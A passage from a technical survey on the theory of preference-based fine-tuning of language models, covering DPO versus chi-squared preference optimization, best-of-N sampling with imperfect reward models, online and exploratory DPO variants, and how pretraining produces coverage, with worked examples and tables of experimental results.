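Other researchers had proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO as a simpler remedy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that this can fail to give a single-policy guarantee unless the class of policies is convex, which it is not for language models.

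#### An example where the data cannot settle the reward

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives one response, which has reward 1/2, with probability 1/2. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). One of these has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner is not told which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0.

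About 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the learner has to guess. The table shows how far the expected reward of each method's optimal policy falls below that of always giving the decent response when n = 10,000 and the learner guesses wrong.

| η | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

χPO does well over a wide range of η, whereas DPO does well only when η is close to log n, about 9.2. Above 2·log n, DPO gives most of its probability to the wrong rare response. In this particular problem a developer who happened to choose η = 9.2 would lose only 0.01 with DPO, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a more elaborate problem in which no choice of η works.

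At η = 20, DPO also lowers the probability of the decent response from 50% to 31%, even though it is the best response in the dataset. Several research groups have seen DPO reduce the probability of both preferred and rejected responses when training real models. In this example, the lost probability goes to a bad response that is not in the dataset.

#### Experiments

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

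| η | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses when the penalty is weak. χPO is much less sensitive, though it also gets worse after four passes at η = 20. The experiment shows that χPO tolerates poor settings better, not that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO, since the best results of the two methods are almost equal. Part of the difference arises because χPO has a stronger penalty at the same η, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy.

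*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion. Its bound for KL regularization is worse than its bound for chi-squared regularization in the worst case, but the difference between the two divergences is modest when the candidate policies cannot move far from the reference.

### When the data or the preferences do not fit

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. Often it did not. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and a developer cannot compute the probabilities that a proprietary model assigned to them. The ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover π.

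Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid this ratio by training several policies. Their algorithm, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into equal, separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a cautious version of DPO, which infers a smaller reward difference from a given preference.
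3. Adjust the policies so that their implied rewards are on a common scale.
4. Give each response a weight equal to the lowest adjusted probability that any of the policies assigns to it, and normalize the weights.

A response keeps a high probability only if every policy gives it a high probability. To avoid computing the normalizing constant, PEPO samples a response from one policy, then accepts or rejects it at random. The further the response's weight is below the probability that policy gives it, the less likely PEPO is to accept it. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree.

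Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage when there are finitely many prompts and responses, with unrelated rewards. They also report improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. The theorem does not extend to reward models that generalize between responses, so the case for using PEPO on language models is mainly empirical.

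Single-policy guarantees also assume that preferences come from a reward function. When they don't, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering such a policy is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which the largest ratio for the target policy is at most 2, but every algorithm has a constant error on at least one of them, however large the dataset. To know that no other policy wins, the learner also needs data on policies that might beat the target. An iterative version of χPO succeeds if, for every policy, the data cover some policy that does nearly as well against it as any other could.

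### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Reward errors cause the same problem in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward model has average squared error v on reference responses to a given prompt. Here C(π_c) is the average ratio for that prompt alone. With rewards between 0 and 1, and omitting logarithms, the expected reward falls short of that of π_c by at most order

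C(π_c)/N + √(N·v),

once N exceeds C(π_c). The first term falls as more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The second comes from errors in the reward model. Best-of-N never makes a response more than N times as likely as it was, so its average ratio is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives √(N·v).

For example, suppose a correct response has reference probability 0.01 and reward 0.9, a worthless response has probability 10^-6 and reward 0, and all other responses also have reward 0. The reward model gives the worthless response a score of 1 and scores every other response accurately, so v is 10^-6. With 1,000 draws, best-of-N almost always returns the correct response and returns the worthless one only 0.1% of the time. With a million draws, it returns the worthless response 63% of the time.

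The general bound reaches its minimum, of order (C(π_c)·v)^(1/3), when N is about (C(π_c)/√v)^(2/3). With C(π_c) = 100 and v = 10^-6, N is about 2,150 and the bound on the shortfall is of order 0.05. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below order √(C(π_c)·v), which is 0.01 here. They also prove that best-of-N cannot match this limit in general, whatever N is.

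#### A pessimistic alternative

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit by sampling from the chi-squared optimum for the learned reward r̂. It has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and choose λ so that the weights max(0, η(r̂ − λ)) average 1 over them.
2. Draw new responses from π_ref one at a time, and accept each with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response. If the algorithm accepts none of N responses, return one further draw.

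The shortfall is at most of order √(C(π_c)·v) + C(π_c)/η + ηv, and setting η to √(C(π_c)/v) makes all three terms equal to √(C(π_c)·v). The method needs at least on the order of η draws, which is 10,000 in the numerical example. The same method with a KL penalty could need as many as e^η draws.

Best-of-N uses N to control both computation and caution, while InferenceTimePessimism controls caution with a separate parameter, η, so its guarantee still holds as N grows. In the example with the overrated response, at η = 1,000 the chi-squared optimum makes that response only about 200 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the algorithm returns it about 0.02% of the time, even with a million draws. A developer still has to choose η without knowing C(π_c) or v.

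#### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on three sets of questions, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems, best-of-N with 8,192 draws reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism increased it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N increased accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%.

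InferenceTimePessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best η for each case but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

The theory suggests why the differences are small. All these questions have answers that are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, then drawing from it until a correct answer appears makes every correct answer exactly 1/p times as likely. The largest ratio for the resulting policy therefore equals its average ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to logarithmic factors when these two ratios are equal. They expect a larger difference under finer grading, such as checking every step of a proof as well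 as its final answer.

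## How much does sampling new responses during training help?

With a fixed dataset, coverage multiplies the number of labels needed. A learner that samples new responses can avoid this by switching to a better source of data as it learns. The two-stage algorithm does this once. Online versions of DPO do it repeatedly. In each round, they sample pairs of responses from the current model, have people or a reward model compare them, and update the model.

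### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues analyse this loop for linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θᵀφ(x,y)),

where φ(x,y) is a vector of d features with length at most 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, and the regularized optimum has weights θ* of length at most R. In each round, the learner samples n pairs of responses from its current policy, has them labelled, and fits a new policy to those n comparisons alone. The DPO loss keeps the original reference policy throughout.

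Suppose the current weights lie within distance r_k of θ*. Let C(r) be the local feature-covariance coverage of π* at radius r. With high probability, the next weights lie within r_{k+1} of θ*, where

r_{k+1}² = A·C(r_k)/n.

The constant A contains the factors that stay the same in every round, including the number of features, η² and logarithms. A smaller radius means better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and shrinks the radius further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

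For example, let R = 5 and n = 3,600A, and use the general bound C(r) ≤ e^(2r).

| Rounds completed | Radius | Bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 141 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 1.03 |

The four rounds use 14,400A comparisons in total. If the learner kept sampling from the reference policy, coverage would stay at 22,000 and, by the same formula, it would need about 76,000,000A comparisons to reach a radius of 0.017. With fewer than about 880A comparisons per round, however, the first update would not be guaranteed to shrink the radius.

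More rounds eventually stop helping, because each update uses only the newest batch. Once coverage is close to 1, the radius stays near √(A/n). To bring the weights within ρ of θ*, on-policy DPO therefore needs about

max( R²/ρ², C·log(R/ρ) )

comparisons, where C = C(R) and rewards have constant size. Kim and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to comparisons of reference responses needs at least order C/ρ² in the worst case. Their summary compares this with C·log(1/ρ), which omits the R²/ρ² term. That term is the larger one when ρ is small, but coverage does not multiply it.

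Regularized suboptimality equals KL(π̂‖π*)/η, which is at most ρ²/η. With R of order η, reaching a regularized suboptimality of ε therefore takes about η/ε + C·log(η/ε) comparisons. Like the two-stage bound, this adds the comparisons needed for coverage to those needed for accuracy. It omits a dependence on the features through A, which grows as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest variance of any unit-length combination of features under π*. The constants are also large. With ten features that vary equally under π* and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem would require about 800 billion comparisons per round in the example above.

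The formula also gives a reason to vary the batch size. Halving the radius takes 4A·C(r)/r² comparisons, which is about 3,500A at r = 5, 30A at r = 1 and 490A at r = 0.1. A developer should therefore collect many labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when accuracy matters, but fewer in between. Kim and colleagues prove that if C(r) grows faster than r², such a schedule removes the logarithmic factor from the number of comparisons that poor coverage requires.

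#### Designing the data in advance

The reference policy's poor coverage still hurts on-policy DPO in its early rounds. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with a sampler based on G-optimal design. For each prompt, they find the distribution over responses that minimizes the largest leverage, measured relative to the average response. They then choose a distribution over prompts in a similar way. In each of two rounds, half the comparisons come from this design and half from the current policy.

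The designed data in the first round limit the error in the estimated reward differences between responses to the same prompt. The learned policy then covers π* well, so responses sampled from it in the second round make the estimate accurate. The total amount of data needed is of order dR²/ρ², where ρ is now the typical error in log π̂ under π*, and this bound doesn't involve C or λ. An earlier algorithm by Xiong and colleagues also avoids dependence on coverage but needs about d rounds.

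Computing the design is difficult because it requires considering every prompt and every possible response. This is feasible for a small set of answers but not for 10^470 texts. Some model would also have to write the chosen responses, including ones that the reference policy almost never gives.

#### Experiments with summaries and chat

Kim and colleagues first trained a small Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger Pythia reward model choosing the better of two summaries. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes on the first round's data stopped improving early and sometimes got worse after the first pass.

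They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. The fixed-data results were measured after three passes over the data, or five for REBEL.

| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
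| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL, calibrated | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The last three methods learn from a reward model's scores instead of sampled preferences, which removes the noise in the labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the error then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n until it reaches the reward model's own error. REBEL makes each round's policy the reference for the next. This weakens the penalty in stages, so the policy moves towards always giving the highest-scoring response. The calibrated version subtracts the reward that earlier rounds have built into the policy, and its performance did not decline in later rounds.

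These results support sampling new responses, but they don't isolate the effect of coverage. In the summary experiment, on-policy DPO trained on new labelled pairs in every round, about five times as many in total as the fixed-data version. Separating the effect of coverage from the effect of more labels would require giving the fixed-data version the same number of labels, all on responses from the original model.

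### Why better policies are better sources of data

Coverage improvement does not depend on linear features. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that a policy's regularized suboptimality limits how badly it can cover π*. Let w = π*(y|x)/π(y|x) for some policy π. Since w averages 1 over responses from π,

E_{π*}[w] − 1 = E_π[ (w − 1)² ] and KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ w − 1 − log w ].

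The left-hand quantity measures coverage, and KL(π‖π*) is η times the regularized suboptimality. The quotient (w − 1)²/(w − 1 − log w) grows with w. With rewards between 0 and R_max, it is enough to consider policies that change each reference probability by a factor of at most e^(ηR_max), so w is at most e^(2ηR_max). Hence

E_{π*}[ π*/π ] ≤ 1 + κ·η·( J(π*) − J(π) ),

where κ is the quotient at the largest possible w, roughly e^(2ηR_max).

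Without regularization, a nearly optimal policy can have no coverage. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.999, a policy that always gives the second loses only 0.001 in reward but never produces the best response. The KL penalty rules out such policies because π* gives both responses some probability.

The bound is less useful when κ is large. With R_max = 1 and a suboptimality of 0.01, it guarantees an average ratio of at most 1.09 at η = 1, but at most about 1,100 at η = 5. Guaranteeing an average ratio below 2 at η = 5 requires a suboptimality below about 0.00001.

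#### Learning from imperfect reward models

Huang, Li and colleagues apply this result by using reward models that only roughly match human preferences to speed up learning. Such a model might come from a similar task in another language, or be a formula that measures overlap with an expert's summary. Each imperfect reward model has its own optimal regularized policy, which the learner can sample from before it has any human labels. The learner doesn't know in advance which of these policies is good, but by the bound above, the one with the highest value has the best coverage guarantee.

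Their algorithm, transfer policy optimization (TPO), uses a fraction of its samples for ordinary online learning. For the rest, it samples from whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated value. One candidate is a policy trained offline on all the data collected so far, so TPO can eventually stop relying on the imperfect rewards. TPO uses optimistic estimates for the fixed candidates, to make sure it tries each of them, and a pessimistic estimate for the policy it is still training.

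The guarantee bounds regret, the total regularized suboptimality of the policies the learner samples from over T rounds. Suppose there are W imperfect rewards and the best of their policies has suboptimality Δ. With a suitable split of the samples, regret is of order W√T until about W²/Δ² rounds, which is 6,400 for W = 4 and Δ = 0.05. Once T is large enough beyond that point, regret is of order √T, with no factors for the complexity of the policy class except logarithmic ones. How large T must be depends on κ, and it can be very large when η is large.

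A simplified version for real models replaces estimated values with win rates against the current policy, which are easier to measure. Huang, Li and colleagues tested it on news summaries with T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They supplied two text-similarity scores and two larger T5 models as imperfect rewards. After three rounds, its policy won 54.0% of comparisons against ordinary iterative DPO, 53.3% against a version that relied only on the worst imperfect reward, and 50.6% against one that relied only on the best. The method found a good reward without advance information about which one it was, but the gain over iterative DPO was modest, and the researchers did not test large models.

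### When the current policy never tries the best response

On-policy DPO gathers new information only by chance. If the reference policy almost never gives the best response, neither the comparisons nor the updates will involve it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two responses in which online DPO can run for ½·e^(η/8) rounds while its regularized suboptimality stays at 1/8 or more. At η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds. The batch-size threshold in Kim and colleagues' theorem reflects the same problem. Coverage improves quickly once the learner has seen enough good responses, but it must first sample some.

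#### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Exploration algorithms deliberately choose responses whose rewards are uncertain. Most rely on optimism, which means acting as if uncertain rewards were as high as the data allow. The learner then earns a high reward if the optimistic estimate is right and gets a label that corrects the estimate if it is wrong.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

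α·Σ log π(ỹ_i),

where the ỹ_i are responses sampled from the reference policy. Minimizing this term makes typical reference responses less likely and leaves more probability for others. It is a form of optimism because it raises the value that the policy implicitly assigns to the best it can do on each prompt.

XPO needs about C_cov·log|Π|/ε² comparisons, multiplied by e^(4R_max) and the square of the range of implied rewards. The coverability C_cov is the largest ratio π/ν over all policies π in the class, with a single distribution ν chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. ν does not have to be the reference policy. With two possible responses, a uniform ν gives C_cov ≤ 2 even if the reference policy gives one response once in a trillion attempts. For a finite class, the average of all the policies gives C_cov ≤ |Π|. The factor e^(4R_max) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and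 is about 55 when R_max = 1, but no factor is exponential in η. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with far fewer comparisons.

Combining optimism with the quadratic loss from KL regularization made logarithmic regret possible. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* introduces KL-UCB, which fits a reward r̂ to numerical ratings, adds an uncertainty bonus b(x,y), and samples from the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(η(r̂ + b)).

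The proof mirrors the one for pessimism. Let Δ = r̂ + b − r. Under optimism Δ is never negative, so the average of Δ² can only grow on the path from π* to the learned policy π̂, and it is largest at π̂:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_π̂[Δ²] ≤ 4η·E_π̂[b²].

Under pessimism, the errors that matter are those on responses from π*, but under optimism they are on responses from π̂. Since the next response is sampled from π̂, training soon collects the labels needed to correct a large error there.

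The total of these squared bonuses depends on the eluder dimension d_E, which measures how much a sequence of new prompts and responses can keep producing rewards that a learner could not predict from the earlier ones. For linear rewards with d features, d_E is of order d·log T. If the rewards of different prompt-response pairs are unrelated, d_E is at least of the order of the number of pairs. The regret bound for KL-UCB is of order η·d_E·log(N_R·T), where N_R is the number of candidate rewards, and it requires no coverage. TPO's later regret bound, of order √T, grows faster with T but avoids the factor d_E.

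#### Sampling without a bonus

The bonus is hard to compute unless the reward is linear. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that logarithmic regret is possible without it. Their learner samples one response from the optimal policy for its current estimate and another from the reference policy, then updates the estimate. When rewards are between 0 and 1, any regularized optimal policy changes each response's reference probability by at most a factor of e^η, so the reference samples provide some information about every response that such a policy might favor.

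The drawback is a factor of e^η in the regret. Their bound for a fixed dataset has a factor of e^(2η+1). With comparisons drawn from the reference policy, η = 5 and ε = 0.01, that bound requires about 180 million comparisons, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Xie and colleagues use a two-response problem to show that online DPO, which also has no bonus, cannot avoid exponential dependence on η.

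The factor e^η matters most when a developer wants high plain reward. If C_base = 100, the general bound on the reward lost to regularization, log(C_base)/η, doesn't fall to 0.05 until η is about 92, where e^η is about 10^40. For questions with right or wrong answers, a much smaller η can be enough, so greedy sampling loses less.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret when preferences do not come from any reward function. In this setting, each policy competes against an opponent, and a KL penalty applies to both. Without the penalty, covering one good policy is not enough, as the previous section described. The penalty helps because it keeps the relevant opponents within a factor of e^η of the reference policy too.

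In simulations with six responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a similar rate. At η = 1 the factor e^η is only 2.7, so the simulations do not measure how much worse greedy sampling does when regularization is weak.

#### Other divergences

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimistic approach to penalties other than reverse KL. The regret is still logarithmic in T but has an additional factor. This factor is the largest value of 1/(w·f''(w)) over all rewards in the convex hull of the candidate class, where w is the ratio of the learned policy to the reference policy and f is the function that defines the penalty. It equals 1 for reverse KL and is at most 1 for a mixture of chi-squared and KL. For forward KL, it equals the largest w, so poor coverage makes the bound worse. In the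 mathematics question at η = 10, the forward KL factor is at least 90.

The theorem excludes the pure chi-squared penalty, under which the policy can give some responses zero probability. Wu, Shi and colleagues also propose sampling according to how sensitive the optimal policy is to errors in the estimated reward. This avoids computing a bonus in every round, and the final policy's suboptimality still falls as 1/T.

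The table converts the regret bounds into the number of labels needed to reach a regularized suboptimality of ε. It omits logarithms of T and 1/ε, except for on-policy DPO. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max for XPO and have constant size elsewhere.

| Method | Feedback | Labels needed | Main structural assumption | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | Comparisons | η/ε + C·log(η/ε) | Linear features that all vary under π* | C can reach e^(2R), with R of order η |
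| XPO | Comparisons | C_cov·log\|Π\|/ε² | Small coverability | e^(4R_max) |
| KL-UCB | Ratings | η·d_E·log N_R/ε | Small eluder dimension | None |
| Greedy sampling | Comparisons | e^η·d_E·log N_R/ε | Small eluder dimension | e^η |
| Optimism with an f-divergence | Comparisons | The KL-UCB bound times the factor for f | Small eluder dimension | None for reverse KL |

### Few labels can still require many samples

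XPO and KL-UCB can learn from few labels even if the reference policy covers good responses poorly. But they have to find the responses with high optimistic estimates, and the bounds do not include the computation this takes. XPO's additional term makes its loss non-convex, so gradient training may not find the minimum. KL-UCB assumes a planning oracle.

Foster and colleagues count the work separately. In their framework, the learner pays for each label and for each response that it samples. It sees a response's features only after sampling that response. They prove a lower bound that holds even if the learner can sample from any linear softmax policy at the same cost as from π_ref. With rewards of size 1, an algorithm that uses fewer labels than one eighth of the number of possible responses must, in the worst case, draw at least order

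min( C*, e^(η/2), e^(d/(2η²)) )

samples. At η = 40 and d = 64,000, the last two terms are both about 500 million.

The hard problem has one prompt and one hidden response with a high reward. A linear softmax policy is unlikely to produce that response unless its weights point almost exactly towards θ*. The learner can try different directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in high dimensions, or it can sample from the reference policy about C* times. Poor coverage therefore increases the computation needed, even when it doesn't increase the number of labels needed. The bound doesn't apply to a learner that gets the response in some other way, such as from a human expert or a different model.

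#### What good coverage makes possible

When C* is moderate, Foster and colleagues' algorithm SpannerSampling needs few labels and a manageable number of samples in the sense of polynomial growth. It works in two phases:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from π_ref, but request labels only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that the labelled pairs do not yet cover. The number of labelled pairs stays bounded however many responses the learner draws.
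2. Repeatedly fit a reward, sample a new response from the corresponding policy, and have it labelled. When a response differs from a reference response in a direction that the first phase did not cover, treat the estimated difference in reward as zero.

Ignoring uncertain differences keeps the learner from seeking responses even rarer than those π* favors. It can then produce each new response by rejection sampling from π_ref, which takes about C* draws.

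With rewards of size 1 and ε below 1/η, the algorithm needs about n = ηd²/ε labels and C*η²n² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10, η = 10, ε = 0.01 and C* = 100, this gives 100,000 labels and 10^14 samples. If C* rises to 10,000, the number of labels stays the same and the number of samples rises to 10^16. The dependence on C* matches the lower bound, but the other factors make the number of samples far too large for the guarantee to be used directly.

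Unlike an ordinary trained model, the algorithm's final policy also requires about C* further draws from π_ref for each answer. Foster and colleagues prove that this extra sampling helps in the worst case, because no algorithm that explores and answers only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both labels and computation, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C* and e^(ηR_max). On-policy DPO is consistent with this result because the number of labels it needs grows with coverage.

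Exploring one token at a time can reduce the computation. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if each of 100 tokens is 1.2 times as likely under π* as under the reference policy, the response is about 80 million times as likely. Foster and colleagues show that a learner can rely on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses if a linear softmax model can represent the optimal policy one token at a time. The learner then doesn't have to wait for a complete good response to appear by chance.

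## How does pretraining produce coverage?

The bounds so far take the reference policy as given. Its coverage comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Developers usually track pretraining by cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) on held-out text, where lower is better. *The Coverage Principle* explains why cross-entropy can be a poor measure of coverage and why next-token prediction can still produce good coverage.

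The paper models the training data as n independent examples. Each consists of a prompt x drawn from μ and a response y drawn from a data distribution π_D(y|x), which represents the process that produced the text. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so next-token prediction is a form of maximum likelihood. It selects the model from a class Π that gives the dataset the highest total log-probability, and this model is the reference policy π_ref.

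### The coverage profile

The coverage profile of π_ref is

Cov_N(π_D‖π_ref) = P_{x∼μ, y∼π_D}[ π_D(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ N ].

If Cov_100 is 0.05, 5% of responses drawn from the data distribution are at least 100 times rarer under the model. Unlike C*, the profile doesn't depend on how far a ratio exceeds N, so a response the model never gives adds only its probability under π_D.

The N in Cov_N corresponds to a number of samples. Let π_T be a policy that does well on some task. If Cov_M(π_T‖π_ref) is at most 1/2, then best-of-N with a perfect reward comes within Cov_M + ε of π_T's expected reward after 2M·log(1/ε) draws, or about 920 for M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Conversely, for any N there is a reward for which best-of-N falls short of π_T's expected reward by at least half of Cov_{2N}. This reward is 1 for responses that are at least 2N times rarer under π_ref than under π_T, and 0 for all others.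 Best-of-N returns each response with at most N times its probability under π_ref, which for these rare responses is at most half their probability under π_T.

A good coverage profile also helps training methods whose guarantees allow any comparison policy, such as χPO. Consider a policy that follows π_T but draws a new response from π_ref whenever π_T picks one that is at least N times less likely under π_ref than under π_T. This policy's largest ratio to π_ref is below N + 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its expected reward is at most Cov_N below that of π_T. If its other assumptions hold, χPO can match this policy with a number of preference comparisons proportional to N, even if π_T's largest ratio to π_ref is infinite.

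#### What the data must already contain

Pretraining imitates π_D, not π_T. *The Coverage Principle* therefore assumes that the data distribution already gives good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Suppose π_D is correct 10% of the time on every prompt, and π_T is π_D restricted to correct responses. Every correct response is then ten times as likely under π_T as under π_D, and

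Cov_N(π_T‖π_ref) ≤ 10·Cov_{N/10}(π_D‖π_ref).

If π_D is correct only once in a million attempts, the factor of 10 becomes a million, and the bound is useless unless the model matches the data almost perfectly. The theory explains how a model inherits coverage from its data, but not how it might solve problems that the data do not. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments consistent with inherited coverage, in which changing the pretraining mixture also changed which behaviors reinforcement learning later amplified.

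### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Cross-entropy equals KL(π_D‖π_ref) plus the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model. Lowering one therefore lowers the other by the same amount. KL is the mean of log(π_D/π_ref) over data responses, while Cov_N is the probability that this log ratio is at least log N. The mean limits how often the log ratio can be large:

Cov_N(π_D‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π_D‖π_ref) / log(N/e), for N > e.

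With KL = 2 and N = 1,000, the denominator is about 5.9, so the bound allows a failure probability of up to 0.34. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 0.05 would require N to be about 6 × 10^17. No bound based on KL alone could be much tighter, because some pairs of distributions nearly reach this one.

The bound gets worse for long responses because KL adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token gives a KL of 10 over 1,000 tokens, which puts the bound at N = 1,000 above 1. More training data reduces KL but may not reduce it enough. *The Coverage Principle* constructs a one-parameter class of models in which any method of choosing a model can have a KL of at least H/(4n), where H is the number of tokens in a response and n is the number of training examples.

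Two models with a KL of 10 can have very different coverage. If the KL comes from small, independent errors spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, about three-quarters of responses are at least 1,000 times rarer under the model than under the data distribution. If the model instead matches the data exactly on 99% of prompts and has a KL of 1 per token on the rest, the overall KL is still 10, but Cov_1000 is at most 0.01. In the second case, making every response ten times longer raises the KL to 100 but doesn't change that limit.

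#### Infinite KL with good coverage

An even simpler case has one prompt and two responses, and the rarer response has probability p under π_D. Maximum likelihood sets the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the data. If p = 0.001 and there are 1,000 examples, the rare response is absent from the data 37% of the time. The model then gives it probability zero, and KL is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N, because the model underestimates only that response's probability.

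With 10,000 examples, the model assigns the rare response more than a tenth of its true probability 99.95% of the time, so Cov_10 is almost always zero. The response is either common enough for the model to learn or so rare that missing it adds little to the coverage profile. With probability at least 1 − δ, the profile is at most of order log(1/δ)/n for every N ≥ 2, even though the expected KL is infinite for every n.

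### Coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* extends this result to general model classes. It assumes realizability, which here means that Π contains π_D, and it assumes that training finds the exact maximum-likelihood model. Let M_Π(α) be the covering number of the models' log-probabilities at precision α. For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most of order

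(1/log N)·min_α[ log M_Π(α)/n + α ] + [ log M_Π(c·log N) + log(1/δ) ]/n,

where c is a small constant. For a finite class, the whole expression is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. It doesn't contain the length of the response.

The comparable bound on KL has an extra factor of log W, where W is the largest ratio of π_D to any model in the class. For the paper's linear models, log W can grow in proportion to response length. Suppose log|Π| is 1,000, there are a million examples, and log W equals the number of tokens in a response. Omitting constants and the δ term, bounding Cov_1000 through KL gives about 0.14 for responses of 1,000 tokens and more than 1 for responses of 10,000 tokens. The theorem gives about 0.001 at both lengths.

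The proof relies on the likelihood a model loses when it fails to cover a training example. Suppose a model gives m of the n training responses at least N times less probability than π_D does. Each of these lowers the model's total log-probability by at least log N relative to π_D. On the other examples, the model can outscore π_D only by chance, and for a finite class the total gain is at most about log|Π|. If m·log N is much larger than that, π_D fits the data better, and maximum likelihood would not have selected the model. So m/n is at most of order log|Π|/(n·log N), which is the first term. The second term accounts for the difference between the failure rates on the training data and on new examples.

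Both terms are unavoidable for maximum likelihood in the worst case. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 halves the first term but may barely change the second.

Length can also return through the complexity of the model class. For linear models with any number of features, *The Coverage Principle* proves a bound of order

√( σ²/(n·log N) ) + B²/n.

B limits the length of each feature vector, and σ² adds up how much the features vary at each token given the preceding text. Predictable tokens add little to σ². If most tokens are unpredictable, σ² can grow in proportion to H, and the number of examples needed for good coverage must then grow with H.

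### When more training makes coverage worse

Without realizability, maximum likelihood can choose a model with poor coverage even when the class contains one with perfect coverage. *The Coverage Principle* shows a similar conflict with small transformers that find paths through graphs. Each graph has four valid paths, and the data always use one of them. One rule picks the path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule picks it in the other 10%. The prompt contains enough information to tell which rule applies, but the model can't learn to do this in the time available.

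A simplified calculation shows why the two measures conflict. Suppose a model has learned both rules but cannot identify which applies. The table compares the probability split that minimizes cross-entropy with an equal split.

| Probability given to each rule's path | KL | Cov_8 | Correct in one draw | Correct within eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 95.7% |
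| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |

In the experiment, a model pretrained on equal numbers of three kinds of graph, including these two, was then trained on the 90/10 mixture. KL fell throughout this second stage, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse as the model shifted towards the more common rule. Across checkpoints, KL and the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N.

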